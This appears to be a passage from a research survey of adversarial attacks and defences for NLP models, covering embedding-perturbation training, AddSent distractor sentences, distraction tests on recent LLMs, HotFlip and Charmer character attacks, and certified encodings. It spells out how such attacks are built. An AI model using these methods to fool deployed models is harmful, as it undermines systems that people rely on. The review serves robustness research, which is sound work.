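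Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to this setting. Ordinary PGD training updates the weights using only the final perturbation, but each backward pass on the way there can also supply the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps these gradients. For each batch of texts with word vectors X, it works as follows:

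1. Start with a small random perturbation δ and a running total of zero for the weight gradients.
2. Run the network on X + δ and compute the gradients of the loss with respect to both the weights and δ.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to the running total, where K is the number of rounds.
4. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K rounds are complete, then update the weights once with the running total.

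Each FreeLB update averages over K versions of every text, as if the batch were K times larger. It is "free" only compared with PGD training, because it needs K forward and backward passes where ordinary fine-tuning needs one.

If dropout switches off different units in each round, each step attacks a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same units off for all K rounds. In RTE, a GLUE dataset with about 2,500 training pairs, the task is to judge whether one text follows from another. RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE was 85.6% without adversarial training, 87.1% with adversarial training when the dropped units changed between rounds, and 88.1% when they stayed the same.

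They did not normalise the word vectors. DeBERTa, a later pretrained model, returned to perturbing normalised vectors, as Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*.

On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of a RoBERTa ensemble, with seven models per task, from 88.5 to 88.8. In contrast, adversarial training had made image classifiers less accurate on clean inputs.

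Zhu and colleagues argued that their attacker was "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can move vectors in ways that no edit can. That would be true if the permitted region also contained every real substitute, but a small ball may not contain any. Their robustness test searched only such balls, using 2,000 steps of PGD to find the largest increase in loss near each text. On RTE, the median increase was 0.0005 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.0003 after FreeLB, so FreeLB was more stable, but the loss barely rose for either model.

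### SMART and TAVAT

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, combined two ways of keeping a model's output steady during fine-tuning. The first adds a smoothness penalty to the loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(x̃ᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ) )

Here xᵢ is the embedded text, x̃ᵢ its perturbed version and f the model's output probabilities. For classification, ℓ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This is close to the virtual adversarial penalty, and Jiang and colleagues credit the earlier work. They set ε to 0.00001 per coordinate, far too small to turn one word into another. The second part, which involves no attacker, penalises the model when an update moves its predictions too far from those produced by a running average of its earlier weights.

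*RanAT4BIE* (2025), a paper on biomedical information extraction, still describes FreeLB and SMART among its reference methods. It notes that SMART updates the weights using only the last perturbation, while FreeLB uses all of them.

Li and Qiu (2021) objected in *TAVAT* that these methods treat every word alike. FreeLB starts each batch from random noise, even though words recur across batches, and limits only the total perturbation of a text. TAVAT, short for token-aware virtual adversarial training, stores one perturbation for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. It starts from the stored perturbation whenever the token appears and replaces it with the updated version after K rounds. TAVAT also scales each token's perturbation by its length relative to the longest token perturbation in the text, which allows larger perturbations for influential words. It uses an ordinary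 FreeLB perturbation alongside these token perturbations.

The gains were largest on tasks with little training data. These are BERT-base's scores on the GLUE development sets, with FreeLB as rerun by Li and Qiu:

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | SMART | TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,500 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 74.0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 54.7 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
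| MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither?) | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are percentage accuracies. TAVAT's advantage was smaller on the GLUE test sets. Li and Qiu report that the overall score rose from 78.3 to 80.9, but their scores for eight individual tasks average 80.0 for BERT, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for TAVAT.

Much of the improvement may not depend on adversarial perturbations. When Jiang and colleagues removed SMART's smoothness penalty, which contains its only adversarial step, accuracy on RTE barely fell, from 71.2% to 70.8%, though MNLI lost 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept a penalty like SMART's but replaced the adversarial perturbation with random noise. In their best runs with RoBERTa, this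 scored 71.2 on CoLA, compared with published scores of 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART. It needed about a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, while the adversarial methods needed at least twice as much. Random noise had given image classifiers almost no protection against attack, so a better GLUE score is poor evidence of robustness.

Few studies tested robustness directly. Jiang and colleagues used ANLI, a fixed set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. With training on ANLI alone, SMART raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%, but nobody searched for changes that would fool the SMART model itself. Li and Qiu ran such a search on IMDB reviews with TextFooler, which replaces words with close synonyms. BERT's accuracy under attack was 13.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 15.8% with TAVAT. TAVAT made the attack harder, raising the number of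 queries per review from 1,134 to 2,093 and the share of words changed from 6.1% to 17.3%, but the attack still succeeded on most reviews.

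## 2017: Jia and Liang's test of reading comprehension

An attacker can also add a sentence to a text without changing the existing words. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used this method to fool all sixteen question-answering models they tested. Retraining one model on the attack seemed to fix the problem until they changed the attack slightly.

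### The SQuAD task

The questions came from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by taking 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paying crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph, 107,785 in all. Every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph, so a model only has to choose where the answer starts and ends.

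A model can get a span partly right, so the usual score is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision P is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, and recall R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model predicted. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model outputs "Elway", then P = 1, R = 1/2 and F1 = 2/3. The scoring program ignores punctuation and articles, uses the best match when people gave several answers, and averages F1 over all questions. In 2017 the best model scored 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people.

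### How AddSent builds a sentence

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One SQuAD paragraph mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. AddSent has four steps:

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites and swaps names and numbers for others with similar word embeddings. In this example, 38 became 37 and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV.
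2. **Invent a fake answer.** A fixed list has one fake answer for each of 26 types of answer. The one for people is "Jeff Dean".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer.
4. **Repair the statement.** Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

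The result was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When this sentence was added to the passage, an ensemble of BiDAF models, a widely used design at the time, changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

AddSent tries all the surviving sentences on the model and keeps the most damaging one. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random and needs no access to the model.

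AddAny drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It starts with ten random common words and revisits each position several times. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that most reduces the F1 expected from the model's probabilities. The search can take thousands of queries per question and produces gibberish. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words.

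### Results for models and people

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent reduced the average F1 of the sixteen models from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang ran the slower attacks on only four of them, including these three:

| Added text | Match-LSTM | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 79.5 |
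| AddCommon | 38.9 | 41.7 | 52.6 | not tested |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 | not tested |

People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but this overstates how much the added sentences misled them. AddSent records the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and people sometimes make mistakes even on an unaltered paragraph. Under AddOneSent, which uses only one version, they lost 3.4 points. When a model answered incorrectly under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had caused the BiDAF ensemble to answer incorrectly and found only one that could be taken as an answer to the question.

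The models seemed to rely heavily on matching words. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under attack, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Long questions were more vulnerable, probably because an altered long question still has many words in common with the original.

Models that scored better on ordinary questions weren't always more resistant to attack. The most robust of the sixteen models, a version of Mnemonic Reader, scored 46.6% under AddSent but scored lower than the BiDAF ensemble on unaltered paragraphs. The model in *QANet* (2018) scored 84.6% on ordinary SQuAD questions but only matched Mnemonic Reader under attack.

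AddSent's sentences also worked on models they hadn't been chosen for. Those selected to fool Match-LSTM cut BiDAF's score to 40.3%, not far above the 34.3% from sentences selected to fool BiDAF itself. AddAny's gibberish worked much less well on other models. Word sequences built against Match-LSTM left BiDAF at 57.1%, while those built against BiDAF reduced it to 4.8%.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

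Jia and Liang distinguished two opposite weaknesses. A model is oversensitive if it reacts to a change that keeps the meaning, as when a film-review classifier reverses its prediction because "discovered" has replaced "found". It is overstable if it ignores a change that alters the meaning. For example, an overstable model may accept either "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" or "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as an answer to a question about Tesla, even though the sentences describe different events.

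Most later text defences address only oversensitivity. They are designed to keep the model's answer the same under edits that should preserve meaning, such as synonym swaps. A model can meet that goal by becoming less sensitive to individual words, and one that gives the same answer to every text meets it perfectly. To resist AddSent, however, a model has to distinguish between similar details, such as the numbers 37 and 38.

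Overstability is also harder to define as a perturbation set. AddSent doesn't change the correct answer, so a certificate is possible in principle. But it would have to cover every added sentence that doesn't contradict that answer, and no word list or limit on edits describes that set.

Training on small shifts in the word embeddings helps only a little. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021), this training improved the F1 of RoBERTa-base by about 5% on AddSent and AddOneSent. A version designed for reading comprehension added about 1% more.

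### Retraining BiDAF on the attack

Jia and Liang tried the obvious defence, which was to train on sentences generated by AddSent. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they ran only AddSent's first three steps and used the uncorrected sentences. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered paragraphs together, and another on the originals alone.

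To test whether the retrained model had learned anything general, they also created AddSentMod. It puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| Test paragraphs | F1, original training | F1, training with AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

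The first two rows show a gain of 35.6 points under attack and a loss of 0.7 on ordinary questions. Under AddSentMod, the gain was only 4.9 points, although that attack is no more sophisticated. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

A model can therefore learn the attack's patterns instead of the distinction the attack exploits. Image networks trained on one-step attacks have a similar weakness, but they train on new examples at every step. AddSent and AddAny were too slow for that, so BiDAF trained on a fixed set of sentences that all followed the same pattern.

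### Removing the pattern

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove these patterns from the training data. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distracting sentence at a random place in the paragraph and replaces the fixed fake answers with real answers to other SQuAD questions, matched by type, so a fake city could be any city in the training answers. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which 20% of the paragraphs were altered.

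| Training data | Unaltered | AddSent | AddSent at the start | AddSent at a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the added sentence affected scores more than the choice of fake answers. A model trained with the sentence always at the end of the paragraph scored 79.5% when it was also at the end in testing and 52.0% when it came first. A model trained with the sentence in random positions but with a fixed set of fake answers lost only about four points when tested with AddSentMod's fake answers.

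Wang and Bansal also marked each word in the question or paragraph that had a synonym or an opposite in the other. Without adversarial training, the marks raised F1 under AddSent by only about two points. With adversarial training, F1 reached 78.9% under AddSent and 84.5% on unaltered paragraphs, so the defence barely lowered F1 on unaltered paragraphs. Ordinary SQuAD questions apparently come with too few misleading sentences for a model to learn to use the marks.

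These results show that varied examples can prevent a model from learning a shortcut that the developer knows about. But the tests varied the same two features as the training, and every added sentence was an altered copy of the question. An attack with some other pattern might fool the model again.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained ELECTRA-base, a pretrained model with 110 million weights, on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples, with extra training to tell similar names and dates apart. This raised the model's share of exactly correct answers on AddSent from 68.9% to 89.9%. They left tests on other adversarial datasets to future work, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain after a change like AddSentMod.

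### Distracting text and models in 2025–2026

Adding meaningless text now barely lowers the average accuracy of strong models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each. But accuracy on some questions can change far more than the average. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall and 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Reasoning before answering reduced such losses but did not eliminate them.

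Text that resembles the question is more damaging, as it was in 2017. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write a misleading passage for each question in eleven benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, whereas a random document reduced it only to 70.8. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. The score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a mathematics contest.

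The content of the distraction helps explain this unevenness. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found that similar-looking problems misled five small open models when those problems suggested a competing rule or calculation, but not when names in the question identified the relevant facts. Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro may handle misleading passages better, but GPT-5.5's stability against invented words is only weak evidence of this.

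Some kinds of training can help models handle misleading passages. Lee and colleagues tried several methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that averaged 24.6 with such passages. Fine-tuning on examples with distractions lowered the average to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful information raised it to 33.4.

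The test in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles AddSent. It adds one irrelevant sentence to a medical exam question, using a term from a wrong option. In one question, a patient joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o chose a single-stranded DNA virus as the cause of the illness. Such figurative remarks lowered the scores of proprietary models by an average of 3.8 points and those of general-purpose open models by 10.9. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

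*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by generating many such sentences for each question and keeping the one that most misled a reference model. Nine other open models, including some that reason before answering, lost 19 to 32 points.

They also found a new case of a defence that relies on patterns in the attack. The defence switches off selected attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. Averaged over four models, it raised accuracy with misleading sentences from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence hinted at the correct option, it cut accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%, because the defended models were avoiding whichever option the sentence suggested. Blocking attention to the added sentence gave about 65% in both cases, close to the accuracy without an added sentence.

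A more careful choice of heads may avoid some of this damage. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) excluded heads that retrieve useful evidence and switched off about ten of the others. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, and the models kept most of the benefit of helpful text. But the irrelevant text suggested no competing answer, so the result provides little evidence about sentences that hint at a wrong one.

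Hong and colleagues' own defence, EXCISE, has to find the distracting sentence without a label. It blocks each sentence in turn and selects the one whose removal most weakens the model's preference for its current answer. That sentence may describe a vital symptom, so EXCISE keeps it blocked only if the model's internal vectors indicate that it fits poorly with the rest of the case. The method raised accuracy on the misleading questions by 16.7 to 22.8 points for three models and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the original questions. Each question took about 25 runs of the model.

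The test used sentences chosen to fool an undefended model, so the gains may not hold against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about EXCISE could write a distraction that fits the case. The check missed 14–19% of distracting remarks about other people's health, possibly because they resemble ordinary medical history.

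## 2017–2020: Kang et al., generated examples and misspellings

Jia and Liang's retrained model had probably just learned the pattern of one attack. Training on examples from a program that alters text in many different ways should give a model fewer such patterns to learn. In *AdvEntuRe*, Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) built such a program for textual entailment. Misspellings are even easier to generate, and other researchers tried both training models on them and correcting them before the text reached the model.

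### Textual entailment

Each example in SNLI, a textual entailment dataset, pairs a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is true. If the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the pair is neutral.

Kang and colleagues used the decomposable attention model, a strong design that compares two sentences word by word. It predicted that "The dog did not eat all of the chickens" entails "The dog ate all of the chickens". It assigned 92.1% confidence to the prediction that a red box being in a blue box entails the blue box being in the red one. Kang and colleagues attributed these errors to gaps in the training data. For instance, SNLI has examples in which "two men" entails "people", but none in which "two dogs" entails "animals".

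### Rules and neural generators

Each rule in AdvEntuRe turns a sentence into a new one and supplies the label for the pair. Most rules come from three existing resources:

- WordNet is a dictionary of relations between words. Replacing a noun or verb with a synonym or a more general word, such as "car" with "vehicle", gives an entailment. Replacing it with its opposite gives a contradiction.
- PPDB is a collection of paraphrases. Kang and colleagues used 24,273 word pairs from it, all labelled as entailments.
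- SICK is an earlier entailment dataset, which supplied 12,508 replacement patterns, each with its own label.

They wrote one further rule, NEGATE, by hand. It adds "not" after a form of "be", or "do not" or "did not" before another verb, and labels the result a contradiction.

The rules ignore context, so some of their labels are wrong. WordNet lists "atmosphere" as a synonym of "air", so the program wrote that a bike rider "catches some atmosphere". Replacing a word with a more general one also gives a wrong label in a negative sentence, since "nobody is driving a car" doesn't entail "nobody is driving a vehicle".

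AdvEntuRe also has a neural generator for each label, trained on the sentence pairs with that label. Given a premise, the generator writes a new hypothesis. Some of the output was sensible, but one neutral hypothesis read "a person is in a blue dog is in a park".

### Combining labels

A sentence and its altered copy make an easy pair because they differ by only a word or so. To get harder pairs, Kang and colleagues matched the original premise with an altered hypothesis and worked out the new label from the two labels they already had.

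Suppose the premise is "A man is playing soccer" and the hypothesis is "A man is playing a game", which the premise entails. A rule changes "man" to "person", giving "A person is playing a game". The original hypothesis entails this new sentence, so the premise does too. If NEGATE had instead produced "A man is not playing a game", the premise would contradict it. But if the premise contradicts the hypothesis and the hypothesis entails the new sentence, the premise and the new sentence could be related in any way.

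The combination table's entries for neutral pairs are less reliable. For example, the premise "A man is driving a vehicle" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A man is driving a car". If a substitution from WordNet then changes "car" to "vehicle", the premise entails the new hypothesis because the two are identical, but the table still gives the label "neutral".

### Alternating training

The resources allow more than 17 million different replacements, enough to overwhelm the real data. For each batch of training pairs, the program therefore picks three applicable rules from each resource for each sentence. It keeps at most one generated pair for each original pair on SNLI, and one for every two on SciTail, a set of 27,000 pairs based on science questions. It generates new examples for every batch so that the classifier can't memorise a few replacements.

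When rules and neural generators work together, training alternates. The classifier first updates its weights to lower its loss on the original and generated pairs. The neural generators then update theirs to raise that loss, and the cycle repeats. The rules stay fixed throughout. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent, with the share of the training data used:

| Training examples | SNLI 1% | SNLI 10% | SNLI 50% | SNLI 100% | SciTail 1% | SciTail 100% |
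|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 57.68 | 75.03 | 82.77 | 84.52 | 56.60 | 74.29 |
| With neural generators | 58.35 | 75.66 | 82.91 | 84.68 | 65.78 | 76.92 |
| With rules | 60.45 | 77.11 | 83.51 | 84.40 | 61.74 | 79.03 |
| With both, alternating | 59.33 | 76.03 | 83.02 | 83.25 | 63.28 | 78.60 |

Generated examples helped most when real ones were scarce. With 1 per cent of SciTail, only 235 pairs, the neural generators raised accuracy by 9.2 points. On the whole of SNLI, the rules left accuracy slightly below the baseline. The alternating method did worse than the rules alone in every SNLI column, so these results give little support for training the generator and classifier against each other. This is possibly because a generator can raise the classifier's loss by writing a sentence that doesn't fit its label, which teaches the classifier something false.

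Using more kinds of rule did not always help either. With 10% of SciTail, *AdvEntuRe* reports 60.84% for the baseline, 69.05% with NEGATE alone and 64.16% with all the rules.

NEGATE also raised accuracy on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain a negation from 76.64% to 82.74%, or about 12 more correct answers. Because 108 of those pairs are contradictions, a classifier could also have improved just by learning to associate "not" with contradiction.

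All these figures are accuracies on ordinary test data, and they show better learning from small datasets. Kang and colleagues ran no attack on the trained classifiers, so they did not measure robustness to a deliberate attacker. The word "adversarial" in their title refers to how they made the training examples.

### Random misspellings in translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested how misspelled input affected translation systems that read characters or pieces of words. They scrambled the letters of each word, replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard, or inserted real mistakes collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners. The real mistakes replaced about 40% of the words in the French test set.

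They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores of their French–English model after training on each kind of text:

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
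| Real mistakes | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mixture of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of noise gave almost complete protection against that kind and none against the others. Training on a mixture of all three lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points and protected against all three, but each of them was in the training data.

Real mistakes were the hardest to imitate. In a sample of about 40 German mistakes, 34% were phonetic and 32% were missing letters, and the artificial noise included neither kind. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on a different mixture of artificial noise did better, recovering between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to real mistakes. It had no significant effect on MTNT, another test of noisy text.

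Belinkov and Bisk also tried representing each word as the average of its letters' vectors, so that the model ignored letter order. Its French score was 34.3 with or without scrambling. But it scored 8 points lower than their main model on clean text, and keyboard typos reduced its score to 4.3. Correcting the text first did not solve the problem either. Google's spelling checker raised Google Translate's score on German with real mistakes from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text, and lowered the Czech score from 12.3 to 11.2.

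Later translation models resist such noise much better without any special training. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, estimated how much quality would fall if every English word had two adjacent letters swapped before translation into French. All the models scored about 88 on clean text, and the estimated loss was 71 points for a conventional model and 4.5 for GPT-3.5. Size alone did not explain the difference, since two multilingual models of about the same size behaved very differently. Correcting the text first also helped the stronger models less. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) found that real-world errors still hurt every model tested, on entailment and two other tasks.

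All this noise was random or collected in advance. An attacker who chooses each letter to suit the model needs far fewer changes.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to choose the letters. Their classifier read AG News items one character at a time. It represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that character's place, so changing the letter a to b means removing the 1 at a and putting one at b. The estimated rise in the loss J is then

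∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two letters at that position. This is the straight-line estimate for word swaps applied to letters. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70 symbols, it replaces 13,800 separate runs of the network.

HotFlip uses beam search to find several flips that work well together. At each step it keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradients for each and extends them by another edit. It treats an inserted or deleted letter as a series of flips, because every later letter in the word moves by one place. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday changed the classifier's label from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

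The gradient estimate also made adversarial training practical. At each training step, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated the gradient once and flipped the highest-scoring letters together, up to 20% of the text. This training cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error on clean text from 8.27% to 7.65%. Two other kinds of training reduced the attack's success less. It still succeeded 87.43% of the time after training on small shifts in the character vectors, the method of Miyato and colleagues, and 95.63% of the time after training on random letter changes.

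A success rate of 69% is still very high. As with one-step training on images, the attack used in training was weaker than the one used in testing, which recomputed the gradient after every flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained and tested this defence only on flips, because insertions and deletions took much longer to generate.

### Recognising words before classifying them

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a second network in front of an unchanged classifier to guess the intended words. Their attacker could add, drop or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but only inside words of at least four letters. They kept the first and last letters fixed on the grounds that people can usually still read words altered this way.

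The recogniser describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same description. It uses the neighbouring words to help resolve other misspellings. Its vocabulary is only 10,000 words. For any other word, it can pass the word through unchanged, use a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, or output the neutral word "a".

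The table gives BERT's accuracy on short film reviews after the most harmful edits found:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser with second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
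| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Adversarial training barely helped because the models did not generalise to misspellings of new words. The one-edit attack tried every permitted change, so no other attack within the same rules can do better. The two-edit attack kept the most promising first change and then searched for a second, so the accuracy measured against it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

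The best defence replaced unknown words with the neutral word "a", although it got 10.6% of words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the second recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues explained this by sensitivity, the number of different inputs an attacker can make the classifier receive divided by the number of misspellings tried. Across all types of edit, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words were left unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. Each distinct output gives the attacker another chance to find a harmful one. The same reasoning explains why BERT, which breaks unfamiliar words into pieces, was more vulnerable than a simpler model that treated all unknown words as one symbol.

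Replacing unknown words lowers accuracy on clean text because the recogniser also replaces correctly spelled names. In paraphrase detection, it reduced BERT's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%. After two edits, however, BERT's accuracy was 82.5% with the recogniser and 31.0% without it.

### Robust encodings

Low sensitivity can also make it possible to prove that misspellings won't change a classifier's answer. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) replaced the recogniser with a fixed table that maps each word or misspelling to one of a limited number of codes, which are all the classifier sees. If the permitted misspellings of a sentence produce only a few coded versions, running the classifier on each version shows whether any of those misspellings changes the answer.

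Different words can share a misspelling. "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so no table that keeps those two words apart can always recover the right one. Jones and colleagues first put all words that share a misspelling into the same cluster. Typos then can't change a word's code, but chains of shared misspellings also join words that have none in common, such as "at" and "about". The same chaining happened when Jia and colleagues merged synonyms.

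Their better method starts with every word in its own cluster and merges clusters as long as this raises

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

Stab (stability) is higher when each word's misspellings map to fewer codes. Fid (fidelity) is higher when common words keep their own codes. Both give more weight to frequent words, and γ sets the balance between the two scores; 0.3 works best. A misspelling that several words share takes the code of the most frequent of those words. Each code is the most common word in its cluster, so a pretrained model such as BERT can process the encoded text.

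Their attacker could make one edit in every word, again sparing first and last letters. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 versions, and a film review has 10⁹⁷ on average. With the balanced clusters, all the versions shared a single coding for 66% of the film reviews. These are average accuracies over six GLUE tasks:

| System | No attack | Under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
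| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | unknown |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1 | 12.2 | unknown |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 | unknown |
| BERT with fully merged clusters | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The recogniser's 35.3% comes from a limited search, so its true robust accuracy is probably much lower. The clusters' true robust accuracy cannot be below the reported figure, because the program checks every coding and counts the rare sentences with more than 10,000 codings as failures. The guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points, but the same table works for every task and any classifier, with no adversarial training.

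### What a front end cannot catch

The proof covers only the permitted typos. It does not cover "Th movie as miserable", because "The" has lost its last letter and "was" its first. It also does not cover a space inserted into "miserable", because neither of the two resulting fragments is one edit from the original word.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, exploited this with an attack called Charmer. It tests each position in the text by putting a space there, tries every character at the positions that matter most, keeps the most harmful change, and repeats the process on the altered text. Against the encodings of Jones and colleagues, an attack that followed the usual rules succeeded 0.96% of the time, but relaxing one rule could raise that to 98.09%. Charmer fooled an undefended BERT on 98.51% of AG News items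 with an average of 3.7 edits, and succeeded more than 95% of the time against Llama 2, a much larger model. Adversarial training against word substitutions made character attacks 3.32 points more successful. Certificates for a wider range of character edits came later.

Some permitted edits also turn one real word into another. Deleting the "l" from "world" leaves "word", and only the rest of the sentence can reveal the error. The front ends help least when the attacker spells everything correctly. Wang and colleagues note that spelling checks perform poorly against changes to whole words or sentences. Jones and colleagues thought their clusters could extend to synonyms, but considered added sentences like those of Jia and Liang much harder to cover.

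## 2018–2020: synonym attacks and the first certificates

A spelling corrector cannot stop an attacker who replaces words with correctly spelled synonyms. In 2018, a program that searched for such replacements fooled a film-review classifier on 97% of the reviews tested. In 2019, two teams trained classifiers with proofs of robustness to such swaps.

### Making the synonym lists

The attack takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, in which known synonyms lie close together and known opposites far apart. As *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* sets out, the adjustment minimises the sum of three penalties. Write d for the cosine distance between two adjusted vectors and d₀ for the distance between the same words beforehand. The penalties are

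- max(0, 1 − d) for each known pair of opposites
- d for each known pair of synonyms
- max(0, d − d₀) for each pair of words that started close together

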